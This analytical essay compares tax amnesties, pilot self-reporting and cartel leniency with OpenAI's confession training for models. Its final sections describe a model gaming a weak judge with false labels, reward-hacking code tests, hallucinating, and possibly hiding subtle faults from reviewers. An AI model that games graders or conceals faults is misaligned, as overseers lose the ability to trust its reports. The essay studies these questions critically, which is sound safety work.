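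Indradi also finds that income tax per active taxpayer was lower after the 2008 program than before it. But the number of active taxpayers rose from 4.5 million in 2007 to 17.7 million in 2011. Many of the new taxpayers probably earned little, which would lower the average even if existing taxpayers paid as much as before. Total income tax rose by about 80 percent over those four years.

The rest of Indradi's argument relies on forecasts to 2042. Income tax including amnesty payments keeps rising, while income tax without them levels off at about 690 trillion rupiah, which Indradi takes as a sign that amnesties may harm future compliance. But the two forecasts use different statistical models. The first extends the recent trend in a straight line, while the second has no trend to extend, so it levels off whatever taxpayers do. The second forecast is also extremely uncertain, with a 95 percent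 range in 2042 from below zero to 1,456 trillion rupiah. The forecasts therefore provide almost no evidence of how taxpayers respond to amnesties.

About 82,000 people who had used the 2016 amnesty, or 8 percent of its participants, came back in the 2022 program to declare assets they had left out the first time. In a separate part of the program, 226,000 individuals settled tax they had evaded between 2016 and 2020. Many Indonesians therefore kept hiding income or assets after an amnesty that was supposed to give them a fresh start. The figures don't show whether they did so because they expected another amnesty or would have evaded anyway.

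The terms of the 2022 program gave taxpayers a reason to expect leniency in the future. The 2016 law had set a penalty of 200 percent of the unpaid tax for participants who did not declare all their assets. According to International Tax Review's *Indonesia’s Tax Amnesty program*, a 2021 law lifted that penalty for people who joined the new program. They still paid 6 to 11 percent of the assets' value, which was more than most would have paid in 2016 but much less than the original penalty.

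### Following the same taxpayers

Tax records for individual debtors avoid some of the problems with national totals. The Dominican Republic opened an amnesty in 2020, after earlier ones in 2001, 2007 and 2012. Debtors could settle by paying 70 percent of what they owed. Gil and colleagues worked with the tax authority on a randomized experiment covering 125,450 people and companies with known tax debts totaling $5.2 billion.

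The tax authority sent nothing to one group and reminded the other four about the amnesty. Three of these four also each received a different message: an appeal to help the country through the pandemic, a warning that failure to pay could lead to prison, or a statement that this was the last chance and that no similar discounts would follow. The last-chance message was meant to lower q, the probability that taxpayers assign to a future amnesty.

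Without any message, 18.3 percent of debtors joined the amnesty. The last-chance message raised this by 1.1 percentage points and the plain reminder by 1.0, so ruling out future amnesties added almost nothing overall. Debtors who had already seen three amnesties may not have believed the last-chance message. Among larger employers, though, it raised participation by about 5 points. Only the prison warning clearly increased the amount people paid, by about $490 per debtor, or 25 percent.

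Gil and colleagues then followed the debtors' income tax payments for two years. They found no sign that any of the messages reduced later payments. Compared with the group that received no message, the estimated changes ranged from $164 a year less to $129 more, against an average payment of about $2,400. But the margins of error were between $450 and $780, so quite large effects are possible in either direction.

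The experiment's design is a more basic reason not to read much into this result. The amnesty covered the whole country, including the group that received no message, so the experiment measures the effect of drawing a few more people into it. Even the prison warning raised participation by only 1.4 percentage points. If all of those extra participants had stopped paying income tax, the average payment in the group that received the warning would have fallen by roughly $35, which the study could not have detected. The messages could also have changed the behavior of people who didn't join, but the study could have detected only a large change.

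Gil and colleagues briefly describe two studies from Argentina that had opposite results. Castro and Scartascini (2019) ran a similar experiment and found that messages about an amnesty made people less likely to pay later tax bills. Lauletta and Campos (2022) found that a property tax amnesty improved later compliance.

Msoni (2026), in *Forgiveness or loophole?*, used tax records to study how a 2017 amnesty in Zambia affected small and medium-sized firms. Eligible firms became about 17 percent more likely to report any sales and 16.5 percent more likely to make a tax payment, but the amounts they reported and paid did not change significantly. The amnesty seems to have brought inactive firms back into the tax system without making firms more honest about their sales. This is encouraging, but it is mainly evidence about firms that had dropped out, whereas the worry about expected amnesties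 is that people who are paying might stop.

### Amnesties in the laboratory

In a laboratory, researchers can decide who gets an amnesty, what to tell participants about the next one, and whether enforcement changes. Participants receive an income in each round and choose how much of it to report. They pay tax on the amount they report, risk an audit, and keep what they earn.

*Amazing Grace* (Alm, McKee and Beck, 1990) reports the first well-known experiment of this kind, which used groups of five people. Average compliance fell after an amnesty. The decline came from people who had been moderately honest, while those who had reported nearly everything continued to do so. The experimenters stressed that there would be no second amnesty, but participants who had been through one became more likely to expect another. The expected-cost model predicts this pattern because q rises after the first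 amnesty and the people closest to the tipping point respond.

Stricter enforcement reversed the result, with compliance higher when an amnesty came with tougher enforcement than when enforcement became tougher on its own. In the experiment, an amnesty added to the effect of a crackdown, as Leonard and Zeckhauser had argued, a question that could not be settled with the American state data. Sanchez Villalba objects that participants in groups of only five probably paid more attention to one another's choices than taxpayers in a large population would.

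*Tax Amnesty and Political Participation*, by Torgler and Schaltegger, reports a later experiment that reached different conclusions. It had 68 participants in Switzerland and 54 in Costa Rica. Each session had 25 rounds, though participants didn't know the number in advance. They received 200 laboratory dollars a round and paid a 20 percent tax on what they reported. The experimenters doubled the tax revenue and divided it equally among the group. The chance of an audit was between 5 and 10 percent, and an audit that found evasion also covered the previous four rounds. Participants took home the equivalent of $7 to $20 in Switzerland and $5 to $15 in Costa Rica.

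In most sessions the amnesty, or a vote on whether to have one, came without warning after round 13. The table shows the average share of income that participants reported before and after that point.

| Session | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No amnesty | 71.4% | 71.0% |
| Amnesty | 80.4% | 82.8% |
| Amnesty, then doubled audit rates and fines | 71.3% | 75.0% |
| Vote on an amnesty | 70.0% | 69.1% |
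| Vote on an amnesty after a discussion | 80.5% | 84.0% |

Compliance rose slightly after an amnesty instead of falling. In the statistical analysis, compliance was no higher after an amnesty with stricter enforcement than after one without it. Both results conflict with those of Alm and colleagues.

In another session, the experimenters promised after the first amnesty that there would be no others, then held a second one. Torgler and Schaltegger conclude that compliance decreases when the state breaks its promise, but the average share of income participants reported rose from 67 percent before the first amnesty to 73 percent after it and 75 percent after the second. In the statistical analysis, the estimated effect of the second amnesty was usually negative, but too small to distinguish from chance.

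The experiment was mainly about voting. Switzerland is one of the few countries that ask voters to approve an amnesty. Its voters rejected one in 1964, and the amnesty of 1969 went ahead only after they had approved a heavily revised law. Torgler and Schaltegger expected that voting would make people feel more responsible for paying. But voting alone had no consistent effect on compliance, which clearly improved only when participants could talk for five minutes beforehand.

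Their explanation starts from how little money participants had to gain by being honest. Someone who cares only about money reports everything if

pf + ms ≥ 1,

where p is the chance of an audit and f is the fine per dollar of evaded tax. The term ms is the part of each tax dollar that comes back to the person who pays it, because the experimenters multiply the revenue by m and the person receives a share s. In the sessions without an amnesty, the left side was only about 0.3. Purely selfish participants would have reported nothing, yet they reported about 70 percent of their income.

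Torgler and Schaltegger therefore add a term α for the discomfort of evading a dollar of tax, so the condition becomes pf + ms + α ≥ 1. Discussion can raise α because people hear that others are willing to pay and come to see evasion as letting the group down. This would work even in groups that reject the amnesty, as all the Swiss groups did. The Costa Rican groups all voted in favor.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from just two conversations, one in each country. In Costa Rica, reported income rose by 5 points in the group that talked and voted and by 10 points in the group that had no amnesty. No group held a discussion without a vote, so discussion alone might have helped just as much.

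Neither experiment told some participants in advance to expect an amnesty and others not to. Indradi summarizes an Indonesian experiment by Riasning and colleagues (2021) that came closer. It varied whether participants knew that amnesties would recur, and those who didn't know were more compliant.

### Why evaders accept an amnesty

People use tax amnesties, which is puzzling. If evading was better than paying when they filed, it should still be better a year later, when an amnesty demands the same tax and audits and fines haven't changed. Their reason for coming forward affects whether expecting an amnesty encourages evasion.

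Evaders may learn only after filing how much evading bothers them. In Malik and Schwab's model, those who then want to be more honest can use an amnesty to correct their returns.

Bayer and colleagues draw on criminology research to offer an explanation based on the passage of time. When people file their returns, the tax is due immediately but any fine is far off, so they give the fine less weight. By the time an amnesty opens, the possible fine is close and they fear it more.

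In their numerical example, a taxpayer with an income of 2 who expects no amnesty hides 0.8. At that point, hiding one more dollar would add 40 cents to the expected fine. When filing, the taxpayer gives future payments three-quarters of their full weight, so this counts as 30 cents, the same as the tax saved. If an amnesty opens unexpectedly, the taxpayer counts the full 40 cents while the tax is still 30 cents, so disclosing becomes the better choice. The taxpayer discloses 0.2 and keeps 0.6 hidden, because the fine per dollar falls as the hidden amount shrinks.

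Bayer and colleagues also allow for the possibility that an evader suddenly learns the authorities are about to find the money, as happened when Germany bought client data from Swiss banks. An amnesty is then a last chance to avoid an almost certain fine.

The taxpayers in the model know in advance that their priorities will change. They plan from the start to use an amnesty if one comes, so they hide more income when an amnesty is likelier. Someone who didn't foresee the change would also come forward during an amnesty, but would not have hidden extra income in anticipation of it. High participation in an amnesty is therefore weak evidence that people had been waiting for it.

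In the model, a taxpayer who expects no amnesty hides 0.8, and one who thinks an amnesty 80 percent likely hides 1.6. If the amnesty opens, both disclose all but 0.6, so the expectation delays the second taxpayer's payments but doesn't increase the amount that stays hidden. The government loses more if it doesn't hold the expected amnesty, because the second taxpayer is then hiding twice as much as the first. In a place like Tucumán, where another amnesty nearly always came, expected forgiveness might mainly have postponed tax payments.

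### Why the findings differ

The studies that find no harm mostly measure total revenue, where extra evasion before an amnesty and extra payments during it can cancel out. Studies that observe people or companies more directly find harm more often, though the Dominican experiment and the two in Argentina and Zambia that report better compliance are exceptions. Bagirgan's review also mentions Langenmayr (2017), which found that a 2009 disclosure program in the United States reduced compliance, even years after it ended.

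Some of the disagreement also comes from what taxpayers expected beforehand. Participants in the experiment by Alm and colleagues had no history of amnesties, so the first one could change their beliefs a great deal. Tucumán's businesses had seen so many that one more changed their beliefs little. Expecting forgiveness could do harm in both places, but the harm would appear as a change only in the experiment. Similarly, in Bagirgan's model, taxpayers can't tell whether their government would ever hold an amnesty until it does, and after that they consider another one more likely than at any other time.

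Stricter enforcement can also hide any damage from an amnesty. Colorado tightened enforcement after its amnesty and Indonesia did so around the time of its 2016 amnesty, while Tucumán left its fines unchanged.

An amnesty can also increase later evasion among people who don't expect another. In a model by Engel and Hines (1998), which Sanchez Villalba describes, auditors who catch someone evading this year then examine earlier years. A person with a long history of evasion therefore has a lot to lose from an audit. An amnesty clears that history, which makes it safer to evade the following year. Revenue falls for a few years and then recovers as people build up new histories. In a study that follows taxpayers for two or three years, this temporary fall could look like a response to anticipated forgiveness, and it would not show up in a study of only the long run.

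Separating these explanations requires knowing what taxpayers expected when they filed. Sanchez Villalba had no such information, and Gil and colleagues tried to change expectations without measuring them. The most direct evidence that expected forgiveness encourages evasion therefore still comes from small laboratory groups. The results of the two main experiments conflict on whether compliance falls after an amnesty.

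## Permanent schemes: pilots' safety reports and cartel leniency

Taxpayers can only guess whether their government will hold another amnesty. Some other schemes always offer forgiveness on published terms, so people know about it before they break a rule. Between 1919 and 1952, for example, the US tax authority had a policy of not prosecuting evaders who came forward and paid. American pilots can avoid penalties by reporting their own mistakes, and companies in a price-fixing cartel can escape fines by reporting the other members. If expected forgiveness always encouraged misconduct, these schemes should have caused a lot of it.

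### A tax amnesty that never closes

Andreoni built a model to test whether a permanent amnesty must be harmful. Taxpayers in the model know their chance of an audit, which doesn't depend on what they report, and audits always uncover the truth. Evasion pays on average, but people dislike risk, so some file honestly. After filing, a person may suffer a loss that no insurance covers, such as poor health. The amnesty then lets anyone correct a return by paying the full tax, with some or all of the fine forgiven.

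Evasion rises only among people who might need the amnesty after bad luck. When they use it, the government recovers both the extra tax they evaded because of the amnesty and the tax they would have evaded anyway.

The extra evasion can be very large. In Andreoni's example, bad luck wipes out a person's income, and people's risk of this is spread evenly from zero to 100 percent. Everybody evades once there is an amnesty. If the tax is 30 percent of income, auditors check one person in ten, and the fine is half of the hidden income on top of the tax, an evader who keeps quiet pays 8 percent of income on average. Half the population has bad luck and pays the full 30 percent through the amnesty, so the government collects 19 percent of total income.

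Whether that is an improvement depends on how many people evaded before. If 60 percent did, the government was collecting 16.8 percent of income, so it gains from the amnesty. If only 20 percent did, it was collecting 25.6 percent, so it loses heavily. In this example, the government breaks even if half the population already evaded. Andreoni adds that the insurance against bad luck can make an amnesty worthwhile even when revenue falls somewhat.

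This is a much narrower defense of permanent amnesties than the paper's title suggests. The defense is strongest where evasion is already widespread, and it assumes that people are honest because they fear audits. Andreoni concedes that if conscience keeps them honest, an amnesty favors the less scrupulous.

Permanent forgiveness of this kind is common. *Voluntary Disclosure of Evaded Taxes* (Langenmayr, 2015) lists the rules in 34 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In 29 of them, the general law reduced or removed the penalties for people who disclosed their evasion before an investigation began. All 29 still demanded the full tax, and nearly all charged interest. Germany charged no fine, while Denmark charged a fine of half the tax.

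In Langenmayr's model, the option to disclose increases evasion because evaders can wait to see whether detection becomes likely, as in the earlier example of the uncertain audit rate. The option can still increase revenue after administrative costs, because evaders can gather their own bank records much more cheaply than investigators can.

Langenmayr compared American deposits in offshore banking centers with deposits from other countries and found that the American disclosure program of 2009 increased evasion. This evidence is indirect, since holding money offshore is not in itself evasion. The United States also ran the program only in certain years, so it was closer to a repeated amnesty than to a permanent one. The World Economic Forum's *Do tax evaders really blow the whistle on themselves?* (2015), a short summary of the research, suggests that governments consider raising the fine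 for evaders who disclose when they expect detection to become more likely, which would make waiting to disclose less attractive.

### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a Trans World Airlines flight crashed in the mountains of northern Virginia, killing 92 people. The crash helped persuade the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to set up a program for reporting hazards and mistakes. The first version, in 1975, got little support because pilots and other aviation workers did not trust the FAA, which could punish them (Eisenbraun 1980, *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*). So in 1976 the FAA arranged for NASA to collect the reports.

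The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current rules. Anyone, including pilots, controllers and mechanics, can send NASA a safety report. NASA stamps the strip that carries the reporter's name and returns it as a receipt, keeping no copy. It also deletes anything else that could identify the people involved. The FAA may not ask for the report or use it to punish anyone. The exceptions are reports about crimes and accidents, which NASA passes to the authorities with the names attached.

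A report therefore doesn't increase a pilot's risk of punishment, and the receipt becomes useful if the FAA learns of the violation some other way. The FAA can still investigate and record that the pilot broke a rule. But it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if all of these conditions hold:

- The pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot noticed it or should have noticed it.
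- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA had not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

In the expected-cost model, a pilot gives up almost nothing to be forgiven. The second condition excludes deliberate acts, so anyone who chooses to break a rule still faces the full penalty. Without it, a pilot could plan an illegal shortcut and the report together. Penalties can also encourage people to take care, and the waiver weakens that incentive. The five-year rule limits this effect. The FAA can still record a violation when it waives the penalty, so a pilot who has used the waiver once may be unable to use it again for five years.

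Someone has to decide which violations were inadvertent. The law firm Shackelford describes a pilot who entered cloud soon after takeoff and climbed more than 2,000 feet without the necessary clearance, close to another aircraft. The board that heard the case refused to waive the penalty because it decided that the pilot could have foreseen the conditions and had acted recklessly.

The original waiver was broader. In the late 1970s, according to Eisenbraun, one timely report protected everyone involved in an incident, including people who hadn't reported it. The FAA complained that it couldn't enforce its rules properly, and in 1979 its head proposed abolishing the immunity. Aviation groups objected strongly, and the FAA settled for a compromise. Under the present rules, people who want the waiver must prove they filed a report themselves.

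It is much easier to show that the system produces information than to show how it affects conduct. An official evaluation in 1979 concluded that it had increased the flow of safety reports. Eisenbraun mentions that the system's alerts led to a dangerously slick runway being resurfaced and outdated charts being corrected. These benefits came from fixing hazards, so they don't show whether pilots broke fewer rules. When the evaluators asked about safety benefits, aviation groups named several, while the FAA's answers were largely negative.

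The number of reports can't show whether the waiver encourages violations, because it can rise when pilots make more mistakes or when they become more willing to admit them. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, an entry in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, advises caution about statistical claims based only on how common such reports are. The FAA justifies the waiver by treating a report as a sign of a "constructive attitude" that will tend to prevent future violations. That may be true, but pilots who report may already have been more careful than others.

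### Companies that turn in their partners

A cartel is a group of companies that secretly agree to keep prices high. Each member usually has evidence against the others, and leniency programs give it a reason to hand that evidence over. Under most programs, the first company to report the cartel pays no fine. The United States has had such a program since 1978, and the European Union since 1996.

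*Leniency programs and cartel prosecution* (Motta and Polo, 2003) shows how leniency can make cartels cheaper to join. In the model, the authorities investigate a cartel with some probability each period, and may fail to prove their case if no company confesses. Suppose they investigate one year in five, prove half of their cases without a confession, and fine each member 100. The expected fine is 10 a year. If members can instead confess once an investigation opens and pay only 20, it falls to 4. Companies could then agree in advance to fix prices, confess whenever they are investigated, and start again afterward.

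A reduced fine of 50 would bring the expected fine back to 10, as Kaplow and Shavell's pricing rule implies. But companies that confess also lose some of their cartel profits, because the authorities force them to compete for a while, so the fine may have to be well below 50 to get them to confess.

Motta and Polo still favor leniency when the authorities have too few resources to prevent cartels from forming. Confessions interrupt more cartels and shorten investigations, which frees staff to open new cases. Motta and Polo suggest that the same reasoning could justify a permanent tax amnesty, which might be worth having even if it reduced compliance, as long as the tax authority could not prevent evasion anyway. Andreoni reaches a similar conclusion with a very different model.

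In Motta and Polo's main model, every company that cooperates gets the reduced fine, so the members can confess together. Spagnolo's *Divide et Impera* emphasizes how leniency can turn members against each other. A company that secretly undercuts the agreed price can take its partners' customers, but it normally remains liable for having joined the cartel, and its partners may retaliate. With leniency, it can report them as it undercuts them and so avoid the fine. Every member knows that the others have this option, so joining a cartel becomes riskier. *Divide et Impera* also recommends using the other members' fines to reward the first company that reports. In theory, large enough fines would then deter cartels completely.

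### Testing leniency in the laboratory

Nobody can count the cartels that stay hidden, so a surge of confessions could mean that cartels are collapsing or that more companies are forming them. *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2008) cites two studies that used indirect methods instead. One found that a 1993 reform of the American leniency program increased deterrence, while the other found no significant increase after the European program began.

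The European Commission fined 510 cartel members between 1998 and 2014, and 89 of them were multiple offenders, according to FREE Policy Briefs, a series on economic policy. Leniency did not prevent all repeat offending, but big companies operate in many markets and might have joined several cartels even without leniency.

In an experiment, researchers can observe every cartel. Bigoni and colleagues had pairs of participants in Stockholm and Rome play rival companies, choosing prices from 0 to 12 over at least 20 rounds. Each player earned 100 points if both charged the competitive price of 3, and 180 if both charged 9. If one player cut the price to 7 while the other stayed at 9, the player who cut earned 296 and the other earned 20.

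Pairs could discuss prices before choosing them, which counted as forming a cartel. In one version of the game this was legal. In the other three, a cartel had a 10 percent chance of detection each round, with a fine of 200 points for each player. Players could also report the cartel, either secretly before they saw the partner's price or openly afterward. With fines alone, a player who reported still paid the full fine. With leniency, a player who reported alone paid nothing, and if both reported at once, each paid half the fine. With rewards, a player who reported alone also received the partner's fine.

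| | No law | Fines alone | Leniency | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds with a cartel | 96.1% | 58.3% | 26.4% | 23.0% |
| Members who undercut the agreed price | 56.4% | 42.4% | 37.3% | 78.2% |
| Undercutters who also reported secretly | – | 0.2% | 70.4% | 90.5% |
| Average price in cartels | 4.97 | 6.14 | 7.02 | 5.34 |
| Average price overall | 4.92 | 5.35 | 4.85 | 3.97 |

Cartels were less than half as common with leniency as with fines alone. Most players who betrayed their partners under leniency reported them at the same time, as Spagnolo's argument predicts. These reports also did lasting damage to trust. Close to 40 percent of convicted cartels re-formed immediately under fines alone, but pairs almost never formed another cartel after one player secretly reported the other under leniency.

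Leniency had much less effect on prices. The average price was about the same as when cartels were legal, because the surviving cartels charged more. Bigoni and colleagues suggest that players kept to their agreements because they expected a betrayal to start a long price war. They also warn that the high cartel price under leniency is partly an artifact, because a secret report ended the cartel, so the cartel average left out any price war that followed. Even so, the large fall in offences brought customers no clear benefit compared with having no law.

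Two partners could have abused the rewards by taking turns reporting each other. Their rewards would have equaled their fines, so the cartel would have cost them nothing. No pair did this. Players formed cartels to betray each other, and they reported 118 of the 120 cartels in the first round.

The experiment did not test Motta and Polo's worry, because players could report only before an investigation began. Partners who confessed together each lost 100 points, while the expected fine for staying quiet was only 20 points a round. Leniency could therefore make betrayal more tempting, but it never reduced the expected fine for partners who stuck together.

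In a later experiment, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (*Trust, Leniency and Deterrence*, 2014) found that high fines combined with leniency strongly deterred cartels even when the authorities had no chance of finding them on their own. A lone tax evader with no chance of being detected faces no expected penalty, however large the fine, but a cartel member still risks being reported by a partner.

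### When partners trust each other

Players in the 2008 experiment could exchange only proposed prices, but members of real cartels can talk freely. When Dijkstra, Haan and Schoonbeek (2021) let players talk freely, leniency delayed cartels but did not deter them. Brisset and Peterlé (2025), in *Impact of Leniency Programs and Follow-on Damages on Cartel Deterrence*, cite another experiment with free communication in which leniency also added no deterrence. Fear of betrayal may therefore do little to deter people who can reassure one another.

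Brisset and Peterlé's own experiment let players report after an investigation had begun. The authorities investigated 20 percent of the time, succeeded in 75 percent of those cases and fined each company 5, so two partners who stayed silent faced an average fine of 0.75 a round each. If both reported once an investigation opened, one of them, chosen at random, paid 1 and the other paid 5. Their average fine was then 0.6 a round each, so confessing was cheaper, as Motta and Polo had feared. But the saving of 0.15 was small compared with the extra 4.5 a round that each company could earn from a successful cartel.

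The experiment's main purpose was to study lawsuits by a cartel's customers. A company that wins leniency escapes the fine but may still owe damages. MAN, which reported a European cartel of truck makers and paid no fine, still faces damage awards worth millions of euros in Spain. In the experiment, each company in an exposed cartel that charged the highest price owed 4.5 in damages on top of any fine. Staying silent then cost an average of about 1.43 a round, slightly less than the 1.5 cost of confessing.

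Players did apply for leniency less often when they could owe damages. They also formed more cartels, although the damages should have discouraged this by making exposure more expensive. Both effects were weaker when a public fund paid the reporting company's share. The increase in cartels contradicted Brisset and Peterlé's predictions, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on expected-cost calculations when offenders must also decide whether to trust each other.

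### Offenders who act alone

Under cartel leniency, the first company to report pays no fine and may keep what it earned from the high prices unless customers sue successfully. Offering a lone offender the same terms would remove deterrence altogether. The taxpayer in the earlier example, who faced an expected penalty of 30, would face none if a free confession were always available. Cartel members can't count on such terms because a partner may report first. An AI model that reports on its own answer has no such partner, so this deterrent is missing.

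Tax disclosure and aviation reporting deal with people who may have acted alone, and they protect deterrence in other ways. Tax evaders who come forward still owe the full tax, so they give up what they gained. Pilots who broke a rule on purpose get no waiver. Both protections depend on outside detection. Evaders have little reason to disclose unless they think someone may find the money, and the FAA can refuse to forgive a deliberate violation only if it learns of the violation independently and can tell it was deliberate.

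## OpenAI's confession training

OpenAI's confession training lacks the safeguards that protect deterrence in tax disclosure and aviation reporting, because a model loses nothing by admitting that it cheated. OpenAI tested the method on a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a model that reasons at length before answering, and published the first results in December 2025. The model usually admitted its misconduct when asked, but it is harder to tell whether the training also made it misbehave more.

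### How the training works

The model first answers an ordinary prompt. A reward model can score the answer for qualities such as correctness, style, helpfulness and safety. This score is the task reward.

To get a confession, the trainers wait until the answer is finished and then send a system message, which is an instruction from the developer and not from the user. The message asks for a report on the answer. OpenAI gives the report three parts:

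- every instruction, constraint and objective, stated or implied, that the answer should have satisfied
- an analysis of whether the answer satisfied each of them
- any uncertainties, ambiguities or difficult judgment calls that came up

For the letter whose sentences should have alternated between 12 and 18 words, the model listed the sentence lengths as an objective and reported that it had not complied. It mentioned the labels it had put after each sentence and said the first sentence didn't appear to have 12 words. Another objective was to describe the sport the letter's fictional chef was trying. The model reported full compliance with that objective and pointed to the relevant sentences.

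A separate judge model scores the confession on whether the list of objectives is complete, the analysis is accurate and the report covers the uncertainties. The judge has no answer key and doesn't see the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Barak, Wu and colleagues said in the discussion under their January 2026 post that showing the chain of thought to the judge didn't seem to help much. They also wanted a method that would still work if future models reason in a form nobody can read. "Honesty" in this training therefore means a report that the judge scores as complete and accurate, which is usually but not always true.

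The score for the confession never changes the score for the answer. OpenAI promises that "nothing the model says in its confession is held against it during training." Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model that cheated receives the confession reward while "still keeping the original reward from the bad behavior."

According to the ML Safety Newsletter, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, OpenAI kept the two rewards apart by using different examples for task training and confession training. Confession examples made up 25 percent of the training. In these, the model did the task and then reported on it, but only the report affected its reward. If so, the model could learn to cheat from the task examples and to admit cheating from the confession examples, but no single cheat earned both rewards.

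Confessions and answers are scored separately, but *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that confession training adjusts the same internal numbers that produce ordinary answers, so it could in theory affect those answers too. The paper instead proposes using a small add-on for honest reporting, which is switched off while the model does its normal work.

### Why admitting a cheat might be the easiest way to score

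A model that can fool the grader of its answers might also fool the judge of its confessions. Barak and colleagues argue that the model has less reason to try to fool the judge, though they don't claim that the judge is harder to fool.

Suppose a model has cheated on a programming task and must then write a confession. It can deny cheating, which fools the judge with probability f, or admit it, which the judge accepts as accurate with probability v. Admitting it earns more reward on average whenever v is greater than f.

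Confessing to blatant cheating should be easy, even if solving the original problem honestly was nearly impossible. The model can point to the line of code that games the test, and the judge only has to check that line, which is much less work than searching the whole program for faults. Because the same model wrote the answer, it can also draw on the internal processing behind that answer, including parts that never appeared in the chain of thought.

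A tax amnesty that worked like this would pay evaders to come forward. Evaders keep quiet only because they might never have to pay anything. Confessing doesn't change the model's task reward, so the model has nothing to protect by keeping quiet. All it can gain by lying is a better score from the judge.

The argument is weaker for misconduct that a judge would struggle to recognize. A commenter on the January post imagined a model that does something subtly wrong, then reports that everything looks fine because a human reviewer would conclude that from the visible evidence. Checking that report is as hard as checking the original answer. Barak and colleagues replied that a model would have to predict almost perfectly what it could get away with. If it sometimes guesses wrong, admitting the fault is safer, especially if the judge gets more computing time than the model did. The commenter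 accepted that confessions could help a good deal with flagrant cheating by today's systems but doubted that they would help much with AI far more capable than people. The published experiments can't settle this disagreement, because it is mostly about future models.

### What the 4.4 percent figure measures

OpenAI tested the trained model on tasks that were unlike those in its training and were designed to provoke misconduct, such as cheating, breaking instructions or inventing facts. Averaged across the tests, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess 4.4 percent of the time.

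That is a share of all runs, and not of the runs in which the model did something wrong. If the model misbehaves in a share m of runs and confesses to a share c of its misbehavior, the figure is

m × (1 − c).

A model that misbehaved in 5 percent of runs and never admitted it would score 5 percent, almost as well as OpenAI's.

According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of the research from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the model confessed to at least half of its misbehavior in eleven of twelve tests. In the other, it concealed or missed more than half. Five tests concerned hallucination, in which a model states invented facts, and their combined results were as follows.

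| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The four figures add up to a little over 95 percent, and the summary does not explain the rest. By these figures, the model hallucinated in about 42 percent of runs and admitted all but about 7 percent of its hallucinations, which is a good rate. But it also confessed in about a fifth of the runs in which it had not hallucinated, so anyone using confessions to screen answers would spend some time on false alarms.

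According to OpenAI, almost all missed confessions came from real confusion. The instructions were ambiguous, or the model didn't realize it had made a mistake. Kaplow and Shavell list this kind of ignorance among the reasons offenders don't report themselves, and a lower penalty for confessing can't fix it.

An average rate of unconfessed misconduct, such as 4.4 percent, doesn't show whether forgiveness encourages misconduct, because it can fall while misconduct rises. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 percent of runs and confesses in 80 percent of those, leaving unconfessed misconduct in 4 percent of all runs. If training raised the confession rate to 95 percent but also tripled misbehavior to 60 percent of runs, unconfessed misconduct would fall to 3 percent. The same problem arises when a government judges a tax amnesty by the money it collected and doesn't count the evasion that continued.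 OpenAI's announcement describes confessions as a way to reveal bad behavior rather than to prevent it.

### Cheating under a weak judge

In one experiment, OpenAI tracked both cheating and confession during training. It deliberately used a weaker model to judge both the answers and the confessions. The chef's letter, in which false labels fooled a judge that counted words badly, comes from this experiment.

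During training, the model's answers looked increasingly good to the weak judge, while a stronger evaluator found that they were getting worse. The weak judge caught about half of the answers with wrong sentence lengths at first, and fewer later on. Meanwhile, the model confessed to more of its wrong answers, and by the end it admitted nearly all of them, even though an equally weak judge was scoring the confessions.

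This is good evidence that admitting a fault can be easier than hiding it. The model had learned that this judge was easy to fool, but it still told the truth in its confession. Barak and colleagues argue that even a judge that counts poorly can confirm that a sentence is the wrong length once somebody points to it.

This result also looks the most like a bad tax amnesty. The model could cheat and confess without penalty, and it did both more and more often. But the weak judge would have rewarded the false labels even if no one had asked for confessions, and that reward is enough to explain why the labels spread.

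To tell whether confession training changed how often the model cheated, OpenAI would need to train the same model on the same tasks with the same weak judge but without confessions. The effect of forgiveness on cheating is the share of cheating answers at the end of training with confessions minus the share without them. The experiment measured only the first share, and the researchers acknowledged in a public exchange that they had not done the run without confessions. The comparison might take several runs, since two training runs with identical settings can produce different results.

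OpenAI's team and an outside researcher discussed the missing run, one without confession training, because they wanted to know whether the training made confessions more honest. The team expected that without it, the accuracy of the confessions would have stayed flat instead of rising. The researcher thought accuracy might have risen anyway, having seen models get better at recognizing cheats as they learned to cheat. The team said it would consider the comparison but couldn't promise it, because the run was technically cumbersome. The run would also show whether the model cheats less when nobody rewards it for admitting to cheating.

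If reward separation works as intended, the confession reward should affect how the model writes confessions but not how it answers, so H₁ and H₀ should be about equal. This is a reasonable prediction from the design, but the weak-judge experiment doesn't test it.

### The other comparison

In its main experiments, OpenAI trained a control model the same way as the confession model but without the confessions. The researchers used it to answer a different question, although it looks like the missing comparison.

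OpenAI's researchers looked at runs in which a model had misbehaved and measured how often its confession mentioned that misbehavior. The control model's rate was already fairly high and stayed roughly level during training, while confession training raised the rate somewhat. Accounts differ on the size of the improvement. The ML Safety Newsletter describes the trained model as "much more likely" to confess than the default one. The researchers describe a more modest effect, saying that GPT-5 Thinking confessed quite well without any special training and that a small amount of confession training brought some improvement.

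The comparison includes only runs in which a model had already misbehaved, so it can't show whether misbehavior became more common. That would require comparing how often the two models misbehaved on the same tests. OpenAI must have these counts, since it had to find the bad runs to ask about them, but it didn't include them in its December announcement or its January post. Publishing them would be the easiest way to get a first answer to whether expected forgiveness encourages misconduct in AI models.

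In January, Barak and colleagues added a comparison of confessions from before and after a newer version of the training. A judge sorted each confession into one of five groups. In the best, the model named the misbehavior and said it had therefore failed an objective, and in the worst, it denied the misbehavior had happened. In the other three, the model mentioned the misbehavior without counting it as a failure, said it was unsure, or left the misbehavior out.

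Training made the model considerably more likely to admit a failed objective when it had behaved badly. Before training, it had often said only that it was unsure. Training changed little when the model had behaved well. The more definite admissions make confessions more useful to anyone who has to act on them.

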